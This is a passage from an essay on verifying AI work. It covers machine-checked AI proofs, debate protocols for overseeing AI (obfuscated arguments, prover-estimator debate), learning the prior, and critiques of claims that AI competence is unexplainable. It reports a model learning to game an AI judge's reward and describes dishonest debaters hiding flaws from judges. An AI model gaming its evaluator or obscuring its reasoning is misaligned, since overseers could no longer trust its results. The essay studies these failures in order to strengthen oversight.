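for every x in certain ranges, which start as late as anyone likes. Here ε can be as small as anyone chooses, so the sums stay below roughly the square root of x. Next, a zero with real part greater than ½ would leave a trace in these sums that the bound rules out, so no such zero exists. Finally, the zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of ½, so none can lie on the other side either.

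Mathematicians understand the second and third parts well and can already explain why the hypothesis follows from the bound. They do not yet understand the bound itself well, because it draws on many areas of number theory at once, so Buzzard's remark applies mainly to the bound.

AI proofs may be unusually hard to understand. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared proofs by the earlier results they relied on. Two AI proofs of the same proposition resembled each other nearly twice as closely as an AI proof resembled a human one, and this gap was more likely to appear in complex proofs. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) predicts that computers will find it much harder to explain formal proofs than to produce them, because an explanation has to suit a particular audience. Rubinstein's and Adriazola's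 drafts suggest that AI can already help a good deal, but a mathematician had to direct the work on both.

A proof that people can read may still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted an unfinished 940-page attempt by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which an expert had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one crucial step that was equivalent to the hypothesis.

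### Five pages from Claude

Twelve days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic released a proof that people could read. It settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe turns, almost every point moves, but the axis stays where it is. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar must happen in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space that still has lengths and angles. They wanted to know whether every transformation that respects addition and scaling, and stretches nothing beyond some fixed factor, must map some smaller part of the space into itself, leaving aside the single point at the centre.

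Claude showed that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing a transformation that maps no smaller part of its space into itself. The paper is five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by the checking project Go Check Yourself, reports that Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The project also ran the Lean version of the proof through three separate checkers, and all three accepted it.

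The difference in length is probably due partly to the kind of answer, since one example is enough to refute a general claim. Even so, a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades turned out to have a five-page solution, and a reader can see why it works.

### Whether a proof has to give insight

The argument over unreadable proofs began with the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and had a computer check each one. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can read all of it and take it in. Nobody could do that with the computer's part. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly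 on something like an experiment, and so changing what counts as a proof.

Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied that people want proofs to be surveyable so that they can check them, and that a computer is a new way of checking. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, a 2026 paper, is closer to Tymoczko's view. It describes how earlier technology moved the standards of mathematics towards those of the natural sciences, which accept well-designed experiments as well as theory.

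The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that few people had seriously doubted the four colour theorem, but that they wanted to understand why it was true. A formal proof of the theorem now exists, which largely answers Tymoczko's worry but doesn't provide that understanding.

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) take up Thurston's complaint and distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp, share and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas, but AI has made it possible to have a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof gives certainty but hold that a real solution needs both kinds. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they add that a proof should let a mathematician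 confirm a theorem without taking anyone's word for it.

Their case is weak on the question of truth. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis, and anyone with a large enough computer can run the checkers. De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than this, since ideas from one proof help with the next. But even there "empty" seems too strong, because people and their AI tools were building on the proof before anyone had fully explained it. McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom had extended the method to a wider family of problems, although the extension still depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet put into Lean.

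Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, treats understanding as work that comes after the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranks three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. The first has a readable paper, the second has a paper that needs more work, and the Riemann proof comes last. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining it, refereeing it and finding its right proof. He also warns that a text can be so smooth that its routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

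Tao does see a drawback to getting the answer first. He wrote on Mastodon in September that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances (Tao, 2026). But mathematicians can still come to understand a proof after they have it. The neuroscientist Tony Zador suggests in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. If he is right, the Riemann proof's length is a large part of why mathematicians don't yet understand it, and they have already started working on that problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects the work to take years.

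### From theorems to plans

The Riemann proof is a clear exception to premise 3, that nobody can put superhuman AI competence into checkable steps. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, and a machine can check every step of the proof. How Claude found those steps may be as hard to explain as a grandmaster's feel for a position, but the theorem doesn't depend on how they were found.

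*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Some parts of the hospital's plan can be tested in this way. Suppose the system claims that every ward will have at least two nurses with five years' experience on every night shift. A simple program could check the rota for all 7,300 shifts (20 wards over 365 nights) in a moment. The director would need to understand only the claim, not why the system arranged the shifts as it did.

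"This plan will go well" has no precise statement that a proof checker could check. Someone evaluating a hospital plan could try to write one, beginning with shorter waits for surgery, but a hospital can shorten its average wait by keeping the most difficult cases off the waiting list. After ruling that out, the evaluator would still have to list the plan's possible side effects. Like the definitions behind the finite simple groups, that list could grow until nobody had checked it properly. Mathematicians also agree on what they are trying to define, while people may disagree about what it means for a plan to go well.

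Even with a perfect list, she would still need to establish the facts. The system might prove that waiting lists will fall *if* no more than a certain number of patients arrive each week. A proof checker could confirm that the conclusion follows, but not how many patients will come. She has only the records the system learned from to estimate that number.

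## Knowledge learned from data and arguments too long to check

Forecasting how many patients will arrive at the director's hospital each week next winter requires learning from past records, because the number cannot be proved. A system trained on millions of these records may forecast well without having an argument for its forecast. In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. People can reason step by step, as in logic and computation, or they can generalise from data, as when someone recognises a kind of case because she has seen many like it.

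Barnes and Christiano tested debate, a method meant to let a person judge reasoning far too long to read. Debate is much better suited to knowledge from reasoning than to knowledge from data.

### Debate over one disputed step

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which has won. Each AI tries to narrow the argument to one small claim on which the other is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI reviews it and says that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI goes through the function step by step. The reviewer disputes a step that relies on a library of ready-made code, and the first AI cites the library's documentation.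 The reviewer replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge can settle this by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the change.

In the idealised theory, the judge can do only quick computations, while the debaters can compute anything. The judge can then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though it may take an astronomically long time. One example is working out who wins certain board games with perfect play. In this theory, a debater who is right has a good reply to every argument, just as a player in a winning position has a good reply to every move.

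The judge also needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that if s simple logical steps are enough to compute an answer, she need look at no more than

log₂ s + 3

bits, or yes-or-no symbols. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. Her opponent, Bob, gives the number of a step he says is wrong, which takes 20 bits if there are about a million steps. The judge reads that number, then the result of the step and the two inputs it depends on, which makes 23 bits. But Alice has had to write out a million steps, and Bob has had to find the bad one. The theorem takes for granted that they can.

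### What experts know but cannot argue

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people, who argued about physics problems in front of judges who were weak at physics. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions, or use a vague word and decide later what they had meant by it. Changes to the rules dealt with much of this. In debates between AIs, for example, a debater may question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a claim, so the copy can't tailor its answer to later arguments.

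Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justified in having 90 per cent confidence in an answer far more often than they can write down an argument that justifies it. The argument must be one that the expert could write in a reasonable time and a layperson could verify at every step. The expert uses concepts that the layperson lacks, and explaining them makes the argument much longer. She may also trust her concepts because they have worked before, rather than because she could derive them from anything simpler.

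In the discussion under the post, Barnes gives the example of a physicist who distrusts an argument because, having done many problems, she feels that its approach will get messy and another would be cleaner. Her feeling is good evidence if it has usually been right, but the judge can't check it as a step in the argument. Barnes concludes that debate probably doesn't work very well for knowledge people gain by finding patterns in data.

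The judge could also test the feeling by showing the physicist fifty finished arguments, half of them wrong, and counting how often she picked out the bad ones. The judge would then be basing her approval on the physicist's record rather than on an explanation. That may be sensible, and a court could rely in the same way on a ballistics expert who had been tested on bullets from known guns.

None of this supports the strong limit, the claim that no finite set of checkable steps could express the competence. Barnes and Christiano's observation is about what experts can write in a reasonable time. They think it plausible that much of what an AI model knows is supported by a long argument whose steps people could understand one by one. They had hoped that debate would let a judge trust such an argument, however long, after seeing only a small part of it.

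### A flaw that neither side can find

They gave up that hope because of what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can make an argument in which both sides know that something is wrong but neither knows where. Barnes and Christiano include a recipe from formal logic, where "if B, then G" is false only when B is true and G is false. Suppose Alice has to defend G, which is false. She picks an unrelated statement B that is as likely to be true as not, and claims:

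if B, then G

if (if B, then G), then G

Together these imply G, so one of them must be false. If B is true, the upper one is false; otherwise the lower one is. If nobody in the debate knows whether B is true, nobody knows which claim to attack. Alice can split each claim in the same way, using new statements. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

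If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. She would have to check 500 to have an even chance. Bob can't help her, because he doesn't know which step is wrong either.

Their best-known example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't find its factors. Alice claims that it has no factors. She picks a number X and says there is no factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could reliably tell which range contains a factor, then which half of that range, and so on, he could factor the number. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor numbers of this kind, and RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

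A judge might not be fooled in this case, because testing whether a number is prime is clearly easier than factoring it. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by the physics problems. For every one they had been studying, they could construct a wrong argument that looked to them just like a right one. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments, so it is uncertain how well the method works against a determined opponent.

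Part of the trouble is that honest arguments are long too. Two reached about 30 claims each before they were half written. If all 30 claims must be true, and the judge is independently 99 per cent sure of each, she should be only 74 per cent sure of the conclusion. If she is 96 per cent sure of each, that falls to 29 per cent. So if she rejected every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw, she would reject most of the good ones.

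Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believe, though their experiments did not show it, that many important decisions have no argument of either sort.

### Why a checkable version exists

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) respond to the objection that some of an AI's computations may not break down into steps people can judge. They appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, so n steps might become n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ. If human judgement and whatever the AI does are both computations, then there is a version of the AI's computation that people can judge step by step, and it is at most polynomially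 longer.

The human version may still be too long to check. If the slowdown is n³, a thousand steps for the AI become a billion for people. Brown-Cohen and Irving also raise the possibility that the human version is about as long as the data the AI learned from, because training has condensed the data into quick heuristics. A data set for a large language model might contain ten trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would take about 76,000 years to finish it.

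The case against the strong limit hardly depends on the thesis, which is a conjecture, or on the claim that human judgement is a computation, which some philosophers deny. Today's AI systems run on ordinary chips, so a finite list of operations shows how a system reached its answer. But as with the face recognition system, a clerk who checked the list would learn only that the machine had calculated correctly.

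Justifying the answer requires showing that the heuristics behind it are reliable. The evidence for a learned heuristic is in the records the system learned from, which are also finite in number. A person could in principle go through them one at a time and check how well each heuristic predicted what happened. She would also have to assume that next year will resemble past years in the ways that matter, but every forecaster has to assume something like that.

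So for what a computer has learned from records, the obstacle to a step-by-step justification is the length limit, not the strong limit. Whether a network's behaviour always has a more revealing explanation than a list of steps is a separate question. The practical issue is how much of the list an overseer can safely skip.

Brown-Cohen and Irving first consider skipping nearly all of the argument. Suppose an AI's argument uses 1,000 quick judgements, each from a learned heuristic, and people would need 1,000 steps to work through each one. The full human version would have a million steps. In a two-level debate, Alice writes out only her 1,000 judgements, and Bob picks one he says is wrong. She then writes out the 1,000 steps behind that judgement, Bob picks one of those, and a person checks it. In total, Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million.

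This works if Bob knows which judgement is wrong. If neither he nor Alice knows, he can only guess. To be sure of catching the error, he has to make Alice expand all 1,000 judgements, which takes the full million steps.

Bob may be able to show that Alice is bluffing. In the factoring example, he could multiply two large primes himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a range that he knows contains one. If she says no, she has claimed to know something she doesn't. This works only if Bob can invent questions whose answers he secretly knows and Alice can't tell them from real ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving give problems for which he can't invent such questions, and they don't yet know how to turn the idea into a general method. In the hospital example, a rival AI might ask the system to forecast a past year whose outcome the system has never seen.

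### Letting the challenger say "I don't know"

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the advantage of hiding a flaw. Alice splits her claim into a few smaller ones. Bob states how likely each one is to be true, and can also say how they are related, but he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then choose one of the claims and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until a person judges the last one.

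Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that one of the four is false and gives each a 25 per cent chance of being the false one. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is out by only a quarter. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error falls to a sixteenth, and after five rounds it is below one in a thousand. Alice is rewarded according to the size of the error she exposes, so she earns almost nothing. An argument whose flaw neither side can find therefore loses, though it often won in the original kind of debate.

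Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can compete with Alice using not much more computation than she does, as long as she splits claims into only a few parts at a time. The size of his task grows roughly as 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts, which gives 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and it assumes that the person at the end judges correctly.

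An honest Alice needs two further things in order to win. She must know the answers to the smaller claims she makes, and her argument must be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number ρ (rho), such that

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong. A low ρ means a sturdy argument. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, and ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs 1,000 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 1,000. Each step might have only one chance in a thousand of being the wrong one, and yet the conclusion could be certain to fail.

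If Alice has only a fragile argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, because their protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. The hospital director must therefore refuse some good plans, and developers who train with MONA also give up some good plans.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error caused by a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

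### Sturdy and fragile arguments

The same three, with Brown-Cohen, have since found a simpler protocol for the same problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob may either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses at once, or pick one of her smaller claims at random for further debate. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 published papers support her main claim, when in fact only a minority do. At least 17 of those 66 smaller claims must be false, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking a false one. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, a single false claim would overturn her majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he shows that her argument is too fragile instead.

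If each claim rests on 99 smaller ones and the debate goes down three levels, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom. With ρ equal to 4 at every level, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion in each debate, and about a 96 per cent chance of catching it within 200 debates. Unlike the 2025 guarantee, this one holds for each question, and Bob doesn't need to know which claim is false.

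Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able AIs, one of which is telling the truth, and an overseer may have no such pair. They show that a judge can instead check a single AI if its result would survive a small share of wrong answers along the way. If the result would survive any 5 per cent of the answers being wrong, a false result must rest on more than 5 per cent wrong answers. In that case, 60 random checks will find at least one wrong answer about 95 per cent of the time, whether there are a thousand answers or a million. Most of the paper is about the harder problem of making sure that the AI really used the answers it shows the judge.

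The hospital director would need about twenty years to check the 40,000 small regularities that may lie behind the forecast. But if no small group of them matters much, a few false ones would not overturn it. Her engineers could test this by removing the 2,000 regularities that favour the plan most and seeing whether the forecast still held. If it did, she could check 60 of the 40,000 at random, which at an hour each would take less than two weeks. So the explanation that looked longest is one of the easier ones to check, though she would have to be able to recognise a false regularity, and a mistake running through all the records could fool her every time.

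The plan's side effects are harder to check. "No ward will become dangerous in any week" covers 20 wards for 52 weeks, and one dangerous week on one ward makes it false. If the director checks 20 of those 1,040 combinations closely, she again has about a 2 per cent chance of finding the bad one. Debate would work well if an opposing AI knew where the danger was, because it could point to it. If the AI had only a general sense that plans like this go wrong, it would be in the same position as the physicist who finds an argument messy.

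Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this if the only way to learn whether a claim is true is to ask a person about it. The number of questions must then grow in proportion to ρ multiplied by itself once for each level of the debate. Checking 1,000 claims that must all be true takes on the order of 1,000 questions. Chen and colleagues cite a similar proof, by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, that no method using a single AI can work for every computation.

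These proofs treat human judgement as a black box that only gives answers. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 is as fragile as an argument can be, since one bad step would ruin it, but computers could check every step because none needed human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims about evidence. The director could similarly define "dangerous" by measurable conditions wherever she can. She could also ask for a plan with a pool of spare nurses who can go to any ward in trouble. One mistake in the rota would then no longer be enough to cause serious harm, so the case for the plan's safety would be less fragile.

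### Debates with AI judges

Researchers have begun to train and test AI debaters, usually with a weaker AI as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained language models on mathematics problems with rewards from an AI judge. When they trained a single model this way, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell, because the model was learning to get high scores from the judge. Training with debate could reduce this problem.

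The judge still has to be fairly good. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that on coding, logic and mathematics problems, hearing two sides helped a judge more than hearing one adviser, but only if the judge's own ability was above a certain threshold. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* found that longer debates made the judge's weaknesses harder to exploit. Optimising both debaters worked no better than optimising one against a fixed critic.

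These results are encouraging about step-by-step knowledge. The researchers chose problems with known answers so that they could measure accuracy, and a debater can state the arguments for most such problems. The results provide much less evidence about a forecast supported only by many past cases.

A few wrong verdicts could also do disproportionate harm. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from her decisions. It constructs cases in which the debaters' mistakes outnumber the judge's by an arbitrarily large factor. These are worst cases, but an occasional wrong label does far less damage in ordinary machine learning.

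### Writing down what the data taught

Lechner and colleagues also argue that AI systems' advantage over people probably comes more from having learned facts that people haven't than from being able to compute more. They think the theory of debate has wrongly concentrated on computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a problem that is intractable in general, and they think it succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that actually occur. Part of their case relies on the unproven assumption that the hardest problems of this kind have no efficient general solution, but the point about learning is plausible without that assumption.

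Christiano proposed a way to access such knowledge, called learning the prior. In statistics, a prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Barnes explains the idea in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* using the example of classifying pictures of dogs. If the huskies in all the labelled pictures happen to be on snow, a network trained on them may learn that a white lower half means "husky", and will then misidentify a husky on grass. A person would not make that mistake, because she already believes that the name of a breed depends on the dog, not the ground it stands on.

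So instead of training a network to label pictures directly, developers would search for a set of written notes, Z, that people could use to label them. The best notes are those with the highest value of

log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

P(Z) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing any pictures. P(y | x, Z) is how likely she thinks the correct label y is for picture x if the notes are true, and the sum runs over all the labelled pictures. The notes "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white at the bottom" might fit the labelled pictures equally well. If she gives the first notes one chance in a hundred of being right and the second one in a million, the first score higher by log 10,000, or about 9.2.

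People judge a sample of notes and a sample of pictures, and models learn to imitate their judgements, so nobody has to look at all the data. Once the search has found the best notes, people use them to label some of the new pictures, including huskies on grass, and another model learns to imitate those labels. The aim is to get the answers a person would have given if she could have learned from every picture.

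For the hospital, the notes might be a handbook on how hospitals work, chosen because it explains millions of past admissions well. One entry might be that patients who live alone stay several days longer in early spring. The director could read the entry, ask whether it was plausible and test it against her own records. People using the handbook, or a model imitating them, would then make the forecast for March. Provided the imitation was good, the handbook would therefore justify the forecast and be a reasonably faithful explanation of it. By contrast, a system trained only to answer questions might learn to give the answers people expect, even when it had the information to give more accurate ones.

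Barnes calls this a research proposal and not yet an algorithm. The main difficulty, which interviewers also met with the neonatal nurses, is that people may not be able to put every kind of knowledge into words at a reasonable length. Showing someone a few huskies is much easier than describing one. Barnes imagines a blind person who labels the pictures from written instructions and has to do arithmetic on each point of the image to find the edges of the dog. Such instructions could be written, but they would be enormously long. People see well enough to fill in what a description of a dog leaves out, but nobody has a similar instinct for how proteins fold.

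Barnes suggests that the notes could include a neural network with labels on its parts. The blind person could then learn that the detectors for pointed ears and a thick coat had both responded, without knowing how they worked. But the labels might be wrong. For example, calling the snow detector a husky detector would fit the original pictures perfectly. A person might reject that label as implausible after noticing that the detector responded to snow and not to ears, tail or coat, but only if she could follow the network's workings well enough to find this odd.

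The notes might also be too long for the director to read. Barnes hopes that debate could help. Two AIs would argue over what the notes imply about a particular case and quote the few entries that bear on it. The director would read those entries and check them against her records. She would still depend on one of the debaters to find any other entry that gave a reason to keep the ward open in March.

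## Whether some competence has no explanation at all

A handbook or a debate can help the director only if the hospital system's knowledge can be written out as steps. This seems possible for anything that runs on an ordinary computer, because the computer carries out a finite list of operations. Some writers nevertheless argue for the strong limit, the claim that part of an AI system's competence has no explanation of any length.

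In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Quan Cheng (2026) argues by contradiction that nobody can fully explain a large language model. If people could, they would have human-readable rules describing what the model does with every input. A program that followed those rules would be an expert system, like the ones engineers built from interviews in the 1980s. But expert systems are much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such rules exist, and that whatever language models can do beyond expert systems is exactly the part nobody can explain.

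The argument uses the term "expert system" in two senses. When Cheng says that a full set of rules would be an expert system, the term covers every program with readable rules, including those nobody has written. The evidence that expert systems are weak covers only programs that engineers wrote using rules experts could recite. Deep Blue also followed explicit instructions, yet it was a strong chess program.

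A person can read any single instruction in a language model, such as "multiply these two numbers", but can't read them all because there are billions. If Cheng replied that the instructions are not human-readable, that would be true only of the whole set, because of the length limit.

Even if no set of rules covered everything a model does, one might still cover everything people value and fail only on inputs such as pages of random letters. No expert system of the 1980s could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, yet a computer can check every step of Claude's proof.

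### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Cheng also argues that an AI couldn't solve the problem by finding explanations that people can't. In Cheng's view, a model can't explain itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself from within. If a larger model explains it, someone must then explain the larger model. A person and a model working together do no better, because neither can fully explain itself.

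In 1931, Gödel proved that for any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from those axioms. This doesn't stop a system from describing itself. His proof depends on arithmetic describing its own formulas and proofs, which he made possible by giving each one a code number. Programs can describe themselves too, and writing one that prints its own complete text is a common programming exercise.

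Alan Turing proved a related result that does limit what people can find out about programs. No single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. But an overseer doesn't need a method that covers them all, and a language model of the usual design does a limited amount of calculation for each word.

The worry about the larger model would be serious if people had to trust it, but they don't have to if it produces steps they can check.

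### The butcher's wrist

Cheng also argues from skill. In a parable from the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic about 2,300 years old, Cook Ding carves an ox with ease. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has used, and so on. Collins thought people could in principle spell out bodily skills like this, however long it took. Cheng argues that they can't, even in principle, because the quantities vary continuously and each depends on all the others, whereas words and rules come in separate pieces.

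But a rule can be a formula, like the one for the bicycle, and formulas can also describe quantities that depend on one another. Suppose that the best wrist angle w, in degrees, and the best force p, in newtons, are

w = 20 + p/2

p = 5 + w/2

The angle and the force depend on each other, but two short lines still describe them completely. Only an angle of 30 degrees and a force of 20 newtons satisfy both lines. Describing a real butcher would take many more quantities and much messier formulas, so the description would be longer but still possible. Earlier in the same paper, Cheng allows that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case.

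The argument works even less well for language models, because they are not continuous. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, and a computer stores each one with limited precision. A parameter stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values. Cheng compares describing a continuous process in discrete terms to copying an oil painting in mosaic, where smaller tiles make the copy closer but never exact. A language model is already discrete, so discrete terms can describe it exactly.

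A description of Cook Ding's skill would leave something out, but a good approximation is enough to check his work, as it was for the cyclist's turn. No geometrical concept exactly fits the shape of a watermelon, as Cheng observes, but a grocer with a tape measure can still find out whether the watermelon will fit in a box.

### Explanations simpler than the model

Cheng also cites a theorem that looks like firmer support. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must disagree with it somewhere. Rao treats the model and the explanation as functions, which turn each input into an output. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. For a model f, an explanation g and a fixed constant c, the complexity gap theorem is

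if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

To prove this, suppose g agreed with f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could not be greater than K(g). This contradicts the theorem's assumption that K(f) is greater than K(g), so g must differ from f on at least one input.

A model with 10 billion parameters of 16 bits each needs 160 billion bits, while a 500-page book holds about 8 million. No one could use a book that long to predict the model's output for every input unless someone could compress the model 20,000-fold.

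None of this supports the strong limit. The theorem is about how short an explanation can be. Rao also proves that a perfect explanation always exists and is exactly as complex as the model, because the model counts as an explanation of itself.

It also doesn't show how often a short explanation is wrong. Suppose the hospital system puts two experienced nurses on every night shift, except for 1,000 arbitrary combinations of ward and date that it learned from faulty records. A one-line rule is wrong only about those 1,000 shifts. The director only needs to know whether any of the exceptions fall next year, and she can check that in next year's rota.

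Explaining how a model behaves near one case can be far easier than explaining it everywhere. Suppose the system's forecast of the average wait for surgery changes by at most 0.1 days for each extra patient a week. Then, as long as the number of patients stays within 20 of what the director expects, the forecast will stay within two days of its current value. By contrast, a table covering every combination of inputs, with ten levels for each, needs 1,000 entries for three inputs and 10 billion for ten. The director does have to choose a wide range, though, because the simple account may fail in a severe influenza winter.

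Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor guide to what people find simple. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, gives an example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). In principle, a short program containing the rules of some board games, the training method and a random starting number determines everything about AlphaZero. AlphaZero is therefore fairly simple by Rao's measure, but nobody could learn from that program why AlphaZero moved its queen back instead of attacking.

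Rao's explanations also need only imitate the model's outputs, so a perfect one would be a second hospital system. A justification does not have to imitate the model at all, as the example of carrying in school arithmetic showed.

Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. This is a good objection to a law requiring a simple account that is right about everything a model might do, but a much weaker one to a law requiring sound reasons for each important decision.

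Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in 2019 that some decisions of an advanced AI will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. His claim depends mostly on requiring complete accuracy, but an explanation can be useful without it. For example, an inspector can use an engineer's account of why a bridge stands even though it leaves out nearly everything about the steel.

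The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to run it step by step. One of his examples, Rule 30, produces rows of black and white cells. The colour of each cell depends only on three cells in the row above, but the pattern looks random and nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting it. According to Cheng, Wolfram argues that an AI people can understand would have to give up the power of such processes. Perhaps it would, but each step of an irreducible process is easy to understand. The process is hard to follow only because it has so many steps, so it is an extreme case of the length limit.

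An AI system can't use a shortcut that doesn't exist, either. If the hospital system predicts next winter's admissions well without simulating every patient's life, the admissions must follow some regularity. The system's own calculations might still be irreducible, in which case the director would do better to look for the regularity in the records than in the network.

### Coincidences that need a reason

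The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes nearly the opposite view to Cheng's, at least about mathematics. His no-coincidence principle is that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10, mathematicians would expect to find out why, though perhaps not to prove it. Prime numbers do show a similar imbalance. Those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians roughly understood the reason even when their only proof still relied on unproved strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

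The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Such a circuit changes a string of 0s and 1s, through many small steps, into another string of the same length, and it never turns two different strings into the same one. The conjecture concerns circuits on strings of 3n digits in which, unusually, no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

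Take n = 10, so that the strings have 30 digits. An input that ends in ten zeros has 20 digits left to vary, which makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such inputs. If the circuit scrambles its inputs as thoroughly as a random shuffle would, each output has one chance in 1,024 of ending in ten zeros. About 1,024 of the outputs should therefore do so. The chance that none does is

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^(−1,024)

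or roughly one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Yet some circuits have the property. One changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0, so an input ending in ten zeros always gives an output ending in ten ones. Once you know how this circuit works, it is no longer surprising that it has the property.

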